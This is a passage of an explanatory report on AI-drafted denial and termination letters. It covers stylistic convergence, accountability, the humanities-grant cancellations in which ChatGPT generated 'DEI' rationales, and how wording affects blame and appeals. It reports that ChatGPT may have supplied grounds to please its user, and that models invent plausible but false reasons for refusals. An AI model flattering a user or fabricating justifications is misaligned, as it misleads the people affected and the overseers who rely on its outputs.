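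Institutions can reduce some of this sameness through the instructions they give a model. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the most obvious answer, the most common metaphor fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. An insurer does not want startling metaphors, but it could give a model its own past letters to imitate. In the HR game, a version of Qwen 3 failed to write blunt, informal emails from a description of that tone alone, but came closer when it had examples.

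### Drafts that people edit

Claims agents who edit AI drafts before sending them may only partly restore their own styles. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to make them sound like their own writing. The edited texts were more varied than the original drafts but less varied than texts people wrote alone. Each person's edited text also resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's own unaided writing. An agent who checks only for accuracy would presumably leave more of the model's style.

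Models can also reduce variety when people do much of the writing. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without help from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Different people's essays were more alike in vocabulary and ideas when they wrote with the model's help.

Polishing seems to affect meaning less. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models rewrote Reddit posts and scientific papers from before ChatGPT's release. In 87 per cent of comparisons, the original and the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. But a score for a whole text might barely change if the rewrite dropped an appeal deadline. Qiu and colleagues found that such scores correlated only moderately with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing.

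### Do models hide who acted?

The best available measurement suggests that at least one model uses the agentless passive, as in "your claim was denied", less than human writers do, though critics of AI-drafted bad news might expect the opposite. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing, blogs and scripts, and split each into two passages of about 500 words. They gave six models the first passage and asked them to continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, counting 66 features of grammar and style.

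GPT-4o used the agentless passive about half as often as the human authors, but it used nominalisations 2.1 times as often. A nominalisation turns a verb or adjective into a noun, as when "we denied your claim" becomes "the denial of your claim". The other instruction-tuned models also used more nominalisations than people did. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found that ChatGPT's style was heavy in nouns and nominalisations, and reported that prompting could only slightly reduce some of the differences from human writing.

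Nominalisations can also hide the actor, but not all do. "The denial of your claim follows a review of your policy" has an active verb but omits who denied the claim, while "our denial of your claim" includes the insurer. Reinhart and colleagues counted nominalisations without checking which ones omitted an actor, so their figures don't show how often models do this. They cite earlier research that found fewer human grammatical subjects in ChatGPT-4's sentences, which is more relevant to the concern about hidden actors.

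Letters often use "I" or "we" to show who made a decision. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models cut pronouns in essays by 31 to 56 per cent even when they made only minimal edits, while people who revised essays usually changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5 per cent. If models edited denial letters in the same way, "we have refused your claim" might become "the claim does not meet the policy requirements". But denial letters may lose fewer pronouns, because essays lose them when a model removes personal experience, which denial letters rarely contain.

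Counting pronouns would also miss the pattern most likely to mislead a recipient, in which a letter can use "we" twice to express sympathy but not to state the decision: "We understand how stressful this is, and we are here to help. Unfortunately, your claim falls outside your coverage." Nobody appears to have counted how often models write denials this way.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute the noun-heavy style mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Versions of Llama 3 without that training wrote much more like people. The study used models from 2024 and did not include letters. A human-written denial may contain far more passives than a blog or a film script, so GPT-4o's low rate of passives in other texts does not show how it would write a denial. The evidence so far supports the claim that instruction-tuned models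 favour nouns, but not that they hide actors more than human letter writers do.

### Tone, content and errors

Similar tone is probably the least harmful kind of convergence, since letters that sound alike can still include everything a recipient needs. Recipients might find the sympathy less sincere once they recognised it from other letters.

Two insurers that refuse similar claims under similar policies should give similar reasons. Similarity becomes a risk when a claims agent supplies no reason and the model invents one. Different models tend to produce similar ideas, so they might give the same plausible explanation, such as "insufficient documentation", to people whose claims failed for unrelated reasons. Their letters would look complete without explaining why the claims were actually refused.

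Shared errors could do more damage, but none of the studies above tested for them. If ten insurers each write their own template, one may forget the appeal deadline while the other nine include it. If all ten use a model that tends to leave the deadline out, customers of all ten could miss the deadline. A regulator comparing the letters might take the omission for normal practice. However, the model's developer could fix a shared fault for everyone at once, while separate templates would have to be corrected one by one. Two models that both write warmly may still make different mistakes, so evidence about tone can't be used to estimate this risk.

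### Form letters compared with AI drafts

Form letters are nearly identical within one institution but can differ between institutions. AI drafting might make letters vary more within an institution and less between institutions. However, the chatbot studies suggest that letters from one insurer would still resemble each other more than they resemble letters from an insurer that uses a different model. On all 25 of Qiu and colleagues' measures, two answers from the same model were more alike on average than answers from different models. Differences between institutions would shrink most where they use the same model and give it similar instructions.

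It is also unclear how much institutions' form letters differed before AI drafting. Business-writing textbooks teach a standard structure for bad news, and lawyers in the same industry guard against similar risks. If most insurers' templates already sounded alike, a model could add variety. Measuring the change would require letters about similar decisions from many institutions, written before and after they adopted AI drafting. Researchers would have to score tone separately from the reasons and appeal instructions, and check those reasons and instructions against the case files.

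Recipients would also find it harder to compare their letters, because a model can give everyone the same explanation in different words. Two people with the same form letter can see that the wording matches, which may help them in court.

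## Who answers for a letter that no one in particular wrote?

The institution that sends a letter is usually legally responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. But the recipient may still find nobody who can explain the decision. With AI drafting, one employee may make the decision, another write the model's instructions and a third send the letter, without any of them knowing why it gives the reason it does.

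### What an individual author supplies

Suppose Paul Reyes, the claims manager in the invented water-damage case, read Ms Hale's file, refused her claim and wrote the letter himself. He knows the reason because he had to settle on one before writing it down. Ms Hale can question him, and he can tell her which part of the plumber's report persuaded him, or admit that he misread it.

His letter and notes are also a record of what he intended. That matters when the lawfulness of a refusal depends on the motive, as it would if Reyes turned Ms Hale down because of her nationality and used the leak as a pretext. An evasive sentence he wrote himself might be evidence of that motive, but a sentence written by a model is little evidence of what anyone at the insurer was thinking.

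Ordinary readers seem to make a similar allowance. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues ran two studies of messages in imagined situations, with 399 participants in total. Participants treated messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether of warmth in an apology or of coldness in a message of blame. In the second study, the label lowered the sender's warmth ratings for thanks and apologies but not for boasts or blame.

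A denial letter usually contains regret and a refusal. If these results apply to such letters, an insurer that labelled its letters as AI-assisted would get less credit for the regret but would not seem harsher for the refusal. However, the studies did not use institutional letters, and a recipient who sees no label may not discount the regret at all.

Reyes could also have declined to write the letter if he thought the decision was unfair. Judging by the die-roll and tax experiments, a model seems less likely to do so.

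Plenty of letters lacked these things before AI. A clerk who fills in a form letter may not know the reason for the decision, and a director who signs a thousand letters may supply only a name. But the recipient of a form letter can see that nobody wrote it for her. A model can produce a paragraph about Ms Hale's kitchen, plumber and policy that reads as though somebody had thought about her case, even if nobody did.

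### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the classic statement of the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials share in a decision, people usually blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge individuals by causal and volitional criteria, which are roughly whether a person's conduct helped bring about the outcome and whether she acted knowingly and freely.

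An example shows how the criteria might apply to AI drafting. An insurer's letters leave out the appeal deadline for six months. An operations director had told the model to keep letters short and reassuring. A lawyer had approved ten sample drafts that all included the deadline. Hundreds of agents then checked the sums in the letters and sent them.

Each of these people helped cause the omission. None of them intended it, but that does not excuse them all. The lawyer is more at fault if she knew that the model words each letter differently and still looked at only ten. An agent is less at fault if her manager allowed her ten seconds per draft and told her to check the figures.

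An investigator following Thompson's approach can find out who knew that the drafts varied, who had the power to require a fixed paragraph about appeals, and who decided how long the checks should take. But this requires the insurer's internal records, and a policyholder has only the letter.

### Accountability sinks

Sometimes the people a recipient can reach had no choice about the decision. The economist Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The publisher's summary, reproduced on the website Progressive Geographies (2024), defines it as a system that delegates decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. One of the summary's examples of modern frustration is an airline passenger who loses a seat on a full flight. The gate employee may agree that this is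 unfair, but she did not write the rule and can't waive it.

Davies also proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes this law from the book. By this standard, Reyes can be accountable for the refusal if he can reverse it, but a call-centre agent who can only read the letter back to Ms Hale cannot. Adding a named signatory to anonymous letters would therefore achieve little if that person had no power over the outcome.

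The word "exactly" in Davies's law is probably too strong. A manager who has moved to another department cannot reopen the claim, but she can still be accountable for it in Bovens's sense. The law works better as a practical test of whether the person on the phone is worth arguing with.

AI drafting could make an existing accountability sink worse, though it does not create one by itself, since it leaves the decision where it was. An agent who writes her own letters has to understand the rule well enough to state it, and she may notice when it produces a silly result. If she only approves finished drafts, she can do the job for years without that understanding, and she would have less to tell a policyholder who called or a manager who could get the rules changed.

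Fixed rules do protect claimants from an agent who dislikes them, since she cannot bend the rules to refuse their claims. Ms Hale might reasonably prefer strict rules to an agent with wide discretion, as long as somebody at the insurer could correct mistakes in the rules.

### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish analysed several well-known accidents and their media coverage. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. The Observer cites the operators at the Three Mile Island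 nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

A claims agent who approves AI drafts is in a similar position. If a letter gives a false reason, her employer can say she was responsible for checking it. Whether it would be fair to blame Allstate's agents for a bad email depends on how much time they have for each one and whether they can see the case file. The company has not published either detail.

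*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) uses Elish's term for almost the opposite effect. The study looked at conversations with AI-suggested replies, and its findings come from 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned to the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to their human partner.

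An institution could benefit from both effects. If the employer blames the agent and the recipient blames the computer, both overlook the managers who chose the tool, wrote its instructions and decided how carefully staff should check its output.

However, this is only an inference from accidents and student conversations. The students were talking to another person, and nobody in the experiment had lost a job or a claim. They shifted blame from their partner to software, which can't show that people would blame an insurer less. A policyholder who discovers that AI wrote her denial might well be angrier with the insurer for using it. She could also blame the AI only if she knew or suspected it was involved.

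### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 holders of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency, lost their funding. The grants were worth over $100 million. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued, and in May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unlawful. Her opinion is the most detailed public account of how a large institution produced a batch of bad-news letters that their apparent author could not answer for.

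The NEH normally makes grants slowly. Outside experts review an application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. The agency had rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. One senior official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only a couple of terminations, and those involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

The 2025 terminations came from a different body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created that year to cut spending. DOGE sent two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Neither had worked in government or managed grants. NEH staff had already rated the agency's recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. Fox looked for reasons to cancel even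 the grants that staff had marked as not applicable.

For each grant, Fox pasted a short description into ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The model had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for the model and did not know what definition it applied. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. The model's answers went into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants, in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

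Many of these rationales make no sense as reasons. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry influenced American building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the project in a sentence and added the tag "#DEI". It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings.

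McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants and supplied them to please him. Nobody tested this, and the wording of the question could explain much of the result, since almost anything in the humanities relates to culture or identity. Either explanation should worry an institution that asks a model to explain its denials, because a model asked for a reason will usually produce something that looks like one.

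Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no link to DEI, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE staff then drafted the termination notices and sent them from email addresses outside the NEH's official system. They typed McDonald's signature at the bottom, with his permission to use his name. By 3 April, Fox had reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had arrived.

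As far as McMahon's opinion describes, ChatGPT produced rationales for the spreadsheets. She does not find that AI wrote these notices. So the case is direct evidence about letters whose real authors stayed hidden, but it applies to AI drafting only by analogy.

The notices were nearly identical. The version McMahon reproduces opens with "Dear NEH Grantee" and has a space for the grant number. It differs from her findings on almost every point that mattered to the recipient.

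| Wording of the notice | What McMahon found |
|---|---|
| The NEH "is terminating your federal grant" | DOGE staff made the decisions and overrode the acting chair |
| The grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms | The terminations did not rest on findings that individual recipients had broken their terms |
| The NEH is "repurposing its funding allocations" | DOGE labelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI and ended them on that ground alone |
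| "/s/ Michael McDonald" | DOGE staff typed the signature |
| Send urgent questions to McDonald's email address | McDonald could not explain the criteria that separated the grants DOGE kept from those it cancelled |

The notice never mentions DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE. It also doesn't explain how to object, although federal rules preserve a recipient's right to challenge some terminations. It names a decision-maker and gives a reason, but both are misleading. This is arguably worse than the anonymous "Claims Department" letter in the water-damage example, because the recipient has no cause to keep looking.

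McDonald contributed almost nothing that an author should. He testified that he was "the final decider", but he did not know why DOGE had spared a project to add entries to an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that also touched on inclusiveness. He objected to some of the terminations, without effect. McMahon calls his name on the letters a "fig leaf", and Davies's test leads to the same conclusion, since McDonald could not change the decisions.

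Some grantees learned more about who had decided to cancel their awards from employees willing to answer them than from the official notice. Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, told one that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award" and that staff like him had not realised it was happening. The director of the research division wrote that "this was not an agency decision".

### Finding the real reasons

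The plaintiffs filed their two lawsuits in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, and presented them as the full record of its decision. None identified the criteria for choosing grants or the people who applied those criteria, and none mentioned keyword searches or generative AI.

In December 2025 the court ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, which brought ChatGPT's role into the record. McMahon writes that the government had not searched for documents in good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the first set was complete. On the plaintiffs' side, the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) also attributes the details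 to sworn testimony and documents that the government had to hand over.

The missing documents affected the case itself. At an early stage of the case, in 2025, McMahon thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech but had not yet shown that they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without legal authority. They later won on both claims, the second because discovery had shown who really made the decisions.

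Despite the thin record, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT, because there was already enough evidence that the government was targeting viewpoints. The president had publicly ordered agencies to end DEI grants. People whose insurer denies a claim for a hidden reason will rarely have a published order to cite.

Using ChatGPT also left better evidence than a hurried human reading would have. Fox asked the model the same question repeatedly, and the question and answers were saved in a spreadsheet. If he had skimmed the descriptions and followed his instincts, the court would have had to rely much more on his memory. An AI drafting tool could create a similar record by storing the instructions and drafts behind each letter, but that would help recipients only if the institution kept the record and could be forced to hand it over.

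### ChatGPT as an excuse

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon compared this to the catchphrase of a Flip Wilson comedy character, "The devil made me do it". She saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT, which she called the government's "chosen instrument".

Her reasons were that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She added that lawyers who file briefs containing court cases that AI invented could try the same excuse, but mostly accept their punishment.

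The same reasoning should apply to letters. An insurer that selects a model, writes its instructions and sends its drafts to policyholders has done everything that DOGE did with ChatGPT. It could hardly disown a false statement in one of those drafts. But McMahon was deciding constitutional claims against the government, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's opinion. A dispute between a policyholder and a private insurer would depend on contract and insurance law.

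WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from terminating the grants. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order also requires the government to withdraw the termination letters, but not to pay the money immediately. It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government planned to appeal.

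### When an officer has verified the letter

A Canadian case from 2026 is closer to AI drafting. Canada refused a residence application, citing job duties the applicant had never had. The refusal came with a notice that an officer had verified the AI-generated content.

According to the notice, an officer had verified the refusal and taken responsibility for its wording. Yet comparing the refusal with the applicant's description of her work should have exposed the mistake. The officer may have checked the text only for tone and format, compared it with a summary that already contained the error, or approved it without reading it closely. An applicant cannot tell which of these happened from a statement that the text was verified.

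The notice might make matters worse for the officer. If she had a minute to approve a long draft, the department can blame the error on her check and leave the drafting system as it is, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Blaming her is fair if she had the whole file and an hour to read it, but the word "verified" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The applicant could at least recognise the invented duties as false. A vague refusal gives its recipient nothing to contradict. If an insurer tells Ms Hale that her swimming pool caused the damage and she has no pool, she knows something has gone wrong. A plausible invented reason, such as a leak that began "several months ago", is more dangerous to her because she may have no way of knowing whether anyone at the insurer ever reached that conclusion.

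### Is it enough that the institution stays liable?

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that it matters little, because the institution is liable whoever drafts the letter. McMahon's ruling supports this view, as does Bovens's observation that courts often hold an organisation to account without identifying the individual at fault. The organisation is also often the better target, because it can pay compensation and change its procedures, while a junior employee can do neither. Searching for a guilty individual may produce another moral crumple zone.

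This is a good reply to the claim that AI drafting leaves nobody responsible, but liability has an effect only when someone invokes it. A recipient has to suspect a wrong before she can complain, and either the letter or some other source has to prompt that suspicion. The humanities grantees could see that more than a thousand colleagues had received the same notice in the same week, they knew about the president's orders, and a few heard from NEH staff. A policyholder who receives a plausible, individually worded denial might have no such information beyond the letter.

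The plaintiffs could also afford to find out more. They included the Authors Guild, with more than 14,000 members, and three national scholarly associations, and more than $100 million in humanities grants was at stake. Suppose that obtaining an institution's internal records and questioning its staff costs $50,000 in legal fees, though the true cost may be much higher. That would be a small fraction of the grants but about eight times Ms Hale's $6,200 claim, so she would probably lose money even if she won.

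Cheaper forums can reduce this gap. An ombudsman or regulator may be able to demand the insurer's file without charging her anything. But she would still have to decide what to complain about, and a false or invented reason for the refusal can lead her to make the wrong argument. If the insurer really refused her claim because of the plumber's report, she should get a second plumber. If a manager had told staff to refuse more kitchen claims that month, a second plumber's report would not address the real reason, and she should tell the regulator.

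Holding an institution liable also does not undo the harm caused by delay. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. The grant was due to run from May 2025 to April 2026, and she says that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job. McMahon's final ruling came the month after the grant would have ended. The provisional order in 2025 limited the damage by stopping the government from committing the money elsewhere.

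The sceptic's case would be much stronger if a recipient could see the decision record behind her letter just by asking. The 27 documents the government first produced show why the request would have to cover more than the institution's own summary. In the humanities case, the useful evidence was the question Fox typed, the answers he received and the emails in which McDonald objected.

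## Do polished letters make people less likely to see and contest a harm?

A recipient will ask for the records behind a letter only if she suspects that something went wrong. Experiments suggest that wording can affect this suspicion, since people blame someone less for a harm when the description leaves out who caused it. But those experiments asked people to judge accidents and strangers' actions, not decisions about themselves. None of them used AI-drafted letters or counted appeals, so they don't show whether AI drafting makes people contest less. Figures from American health insurance show that patients appeal few denials, mostly because, they say, they don't know their rights, lack time or expect to lose.

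### How a harm becomes a complaint

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the path from a harm to a dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury when she recognises that an experience has harmed her. She blames when she holds someone else at fault and believes that something could be done about it. She claims when she tells whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they reject it, even just by stalling.

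Their example is shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. They named the injury when they began to see this as a problem, and blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible. Until then they were already ill but had nothing to claim for.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most harms drop out at the early steps, before courts or appeals panels see them. They also point out that a failure to notice a harm may be "self-induced or externally manipulated". For example, people living downwind of a nuclear test site might not learn that radiation made them ill because those responsible control the information.

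A refusal letter usually arrives after someone has made a claim. Ms Hale, the policyholder in the invented water-damage case, knows that her kitchen flooded and has asked for $6,200. If her insurer wrongly refuses, the refusal is a second injury, and she has to go through the three steps again to contest it. She must notice that the refusal may be wrong, blame the insurer rather than herself or bad luck, and ask for a review.

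### Noticing the harm

A letter can hide part of a harm, but rarely all of it. A laid-off worker knows she has no job, and a patient notices a bill that her insurer didn't pay, but she may miss a partial denial. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. A letter that began "We are pleased to approve ten sessions" would be accurate, but a patient who stopped reading there might not realise that her insurer had refused the other four. About 27 per cent of the denials in KFF's data were partial.

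A letter in any tone can also hide a mistake by leaving out a fact. If Ms Hale's letter never mentions the plumber's report, she can't tell that the claims manager misread it.

Softer words might still matter if they make the decision itself seem more acceptable. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested this in four studies with 1,906 American participants by describing the same actions in agreeable or disagreeable terms. In one pair of statements, Emily works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). In the first two studies, participants rated how far they agreed with the action and how true or deceptive the statement was. In the third, they judged the person making the statement, and in the fourth, some of them received factual details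 about the event.

Participants judged the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable terms. Yet they considered both versions largely truthful and saw people who used either version as more moral and trustworthy than liars. Extra detail weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. An institution could therefore use euphemisms without readers concluding that it had lied.

The finding about detail suggests that euphemism in a denial letter might work best on matters the reader knows little about. Ms Hale knows her kitchen well, so calling the flood a "recent submission" will not make it seem less bad to her. But she knows almost nothing about how the insurer reached its decision, so if the letter describes a ten-second glance at her file as "a careful review", the refusal may seem fairer than it was.

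Applying this to letters is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The participants judged fictional people, and Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that they knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests. A policyholder knows that her insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so she may discount its choice of words. She also has more reason to read carefully than a participant rating sentences about a fictional person.

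Measuring whether recipients miss an injury is difficult because asking about it can make them notice it. Felstiner and colleagues describe this problem with shipyard workers, whose view of their own health might change once a researcher asked about symptoms. A survey asking people whether their insurer ever refused them unfairly could have the same effect. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes use documents instead, such as loan contracts to identify house buyers with unfair terms.

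### Blaming someone

Of all the features of sanitised language, agentless wording has the most direct evidence about blame. *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) reports three studies that gave people two versions of a story, which differed only in whether a person was the subject of the sentences about the damage.

Participants in the first study read about a restaurant fire that starts when a diner, Mrs Smith, stands up and her napkin touches a candle. In one version she "had ignited the napkin", toppled the candle and overturned the table. In the other "the napkin had ignited", the candle toppled and the table overturned. Participants rated her blame from 1 to 7, then decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

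The second study tested whether wording affects the payment directly or only by changing how much people blame Mrs Smith. The researchers told participants that an independent panel had already rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Participants made her pay more when the panel's rating was higher, but the wording also had its own effect on the payment.

The third study used an event that nearly all participants had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast during a performance. In one version of the text, he unfastened a snap and tore her costume, while in the other a snap unfastened and the costume tore. Some participants also watched a video of the moment, before or after reading.

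| Study | Participants | What they judged | Person as subject | No person as subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | The same 236 | Payment towards $1,500 | $935 | $689 |
| Fire with a panel's rating | 179 students | Payment towards $1,500 | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | 589 people online | Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
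| Super Bowl | The same group, less 8 outliers | Fine for Timberlake | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The effect on blame in the first study was moderate, about half a standard deviation. In the Super Bowl study, wording mattered even to people who had seen the video, which suggests that knowing the facts does not fully protect readers from the effect of wording. Participants who read the agentless version also attributed more of the outcome to chance, 43 per cent against 34. They did not shift blame to Jackson or to CBS, the broadcaster.

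Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, published their plans, then repeated the first two studies with the original materials. They got the same results with a large sample of native English speakers in the United States. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the money. The effect may therefore be weaker or absent for people who read their letters in other languages.

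But these experiments tested a slightly different kind of grammar from the one that critics of bad-news letters complain about. Fausey and Boroditsky compared "she ignited the napkin" with "the napkin ignited", which they distinguish from the contrast between active and passive sentences. "Your claim was denied" is passive, and any reader can infer that somebody denied it. "Your claim did not qualify" is closer to "the napkin ignited", because it describes the outcome as something the claim did by itself. If the results apply to denial letters, they apply best to sentences like "Your claim did not qualify", which an institution could still use if it banned the passive voice.

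In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee analysed more than 22,000 descriptions of conflicts on a forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Posters' use of the passive voice to describe themselves differed with the judgement they received. This doesn't show that the wording affected the judgements, because posters who had behaved badly may also have described their behaviour differently.

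Fausey and Boroditsky make the same point using old court records. At London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913, 77 per cent of cases with "burned it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict, against 57 per cent of those with "it burned". The phrase may have influenced the court, or witnesses may have chosen it because the defendant plainly did it. A later experiment, reported in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, supports the second explanation. People watched an event and described it in their own words, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to say that someone had done it.

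A recipient who believes that her insurer refused her claim on purpose might therefore read "your claim did not qualify" and tell her sister "they turned me down", supplying the agent that the letter left out. Mrs Smith's fire was an accident, so readers had some reason to wonder how much of it was her doing. Recipients already know that a denial is the insurer's decision, so agentless wording probably has a smaller effect in denial letters than in the restaurant story. The effect could be larger when an employer blames market conditions in a layoff notice, because workers may find it hard to tell how much choice the employer had.

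Wording could also lead a recipient to blame herself. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on how people explain events, which suggests that those who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain about it. If a letter mentions only the recipient, as in "You did not provide sufficient documentation", she may conclude that the refusal was her own fault. The sentence is useful if she did leave out a document and the sentence also names it, but if the insurer lost the document, it leads her to look for a mistake she did not make.

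However, someone can appeal without strongly blaming anyone. Ms Hale might think the claims manager made an honest mistake and still want her $6,200. The appeals desk will ask her for evidence of when the leak began, not her view on who was at fault. A fall of 0.8 points on a blame scale could therefore leave the number of appeals unchanged.

### Kind treatment and letting go

Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 recently fired or laid-off workers. They asked about many possible influences on whether workers considered or filed a legal claim for wrongful termination. The two most strongly related to claims were how workers felt their employers had treated them at the time of termination and how much they expected to win.

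Workers who decide to sue might afterwards remember their treatment as worse than it was. To check this, Lind and colleagues interviewed 163 of the workers again four months later. Their statistical analysis indicated that the workers' feelings and expectations led to the claims. That conclusion depends on their model and on a sixth of the original sample, and they could not randomly assign workers to kind or unkind dismissals. It is still stronger evidence than a story about a restaurant, because these workers had actually lost their jobs and had to decide whether to sue.

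The study suggests that employers can reduce legal claims by treating people well when dismissing them, and Lind and colleagues offer practical advice for doing this. Good treatment is worth having for its own sake, but it might dissuade workers with strong legal cases from suing as well as those with no case, and those with strong cases would give up money they were owed. The study also covers treatment as a whole, including what managers said in person, so it can't show how much a letter contributes.

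Consoling someone can benefit the person who does it. Confidence tricksters "cool out" a victim by calming him after his loss, so that he accepts it instead of going to the police. Felstiner and colleagues apply the phrase to lawyers, citing Stewart Macaulay's study of how lawyers handled consumers' complaints about faulty goods. The lawyers typically persuaded the client that the grievance was not serious, that nobody could remedy it, or that it was not worth pursuing. Some were reluctant to press claims for fear of offending businesses that might become clients. An angry client could leave with only the feeling that someone had listened to him.

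A denial letter can have the same effect with a sentence such as "We know this is disappointing, and we hope this letter helps you move forward", even if nobody at the insurer intends it. A manager might ask a drafting tool for letters that customers rate highly and that lead to fewer calls, and then keep whichever instructions produce them. She could not tell from those figures whether some of the letters score well because they persuade people to drop good claims.

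Much of this consolation is harmless, and some is kind. An applicant who narrowly missed a grant gains nothing from months of resentment if the committee judged fairly. A lawyer who truthfully tells a client that his case is hopeless saves him money. Consolation becomes a problem when an institution offers it instead of telling the recipient how to challenge the decision.

### How often people contest health denials

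American health insurers report how many of their denials people appeal, providing rare large-scale data on how often people contest decisions against them. Staff or software made the decisions to deny, and the figures do not show who or what wrote the letters.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 per cent of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, roughly three in every thousand. Medicare is the federal programme mainly for older Americans, and more than half of the people on it have private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. People appealed far more often in those plans, but the Medicare Advantage figures concern prior authorisation,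 in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it.

| Denials | Year | Share appealed | Result of the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-network claims, HealthCare.gov plans | 2024 | About 0.3% | Insurers upheld 66% of denials |
| Prior authorisation, Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 11.5% | Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% |
| Prior authorisation, traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | Reviewers reversed 28.7% |

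Patients who lose an appeal to a HealthCare.gov insurer can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer. They did this at least 5,881 times in 2024, which was 4 per cent of the denials that insurers had upheld.

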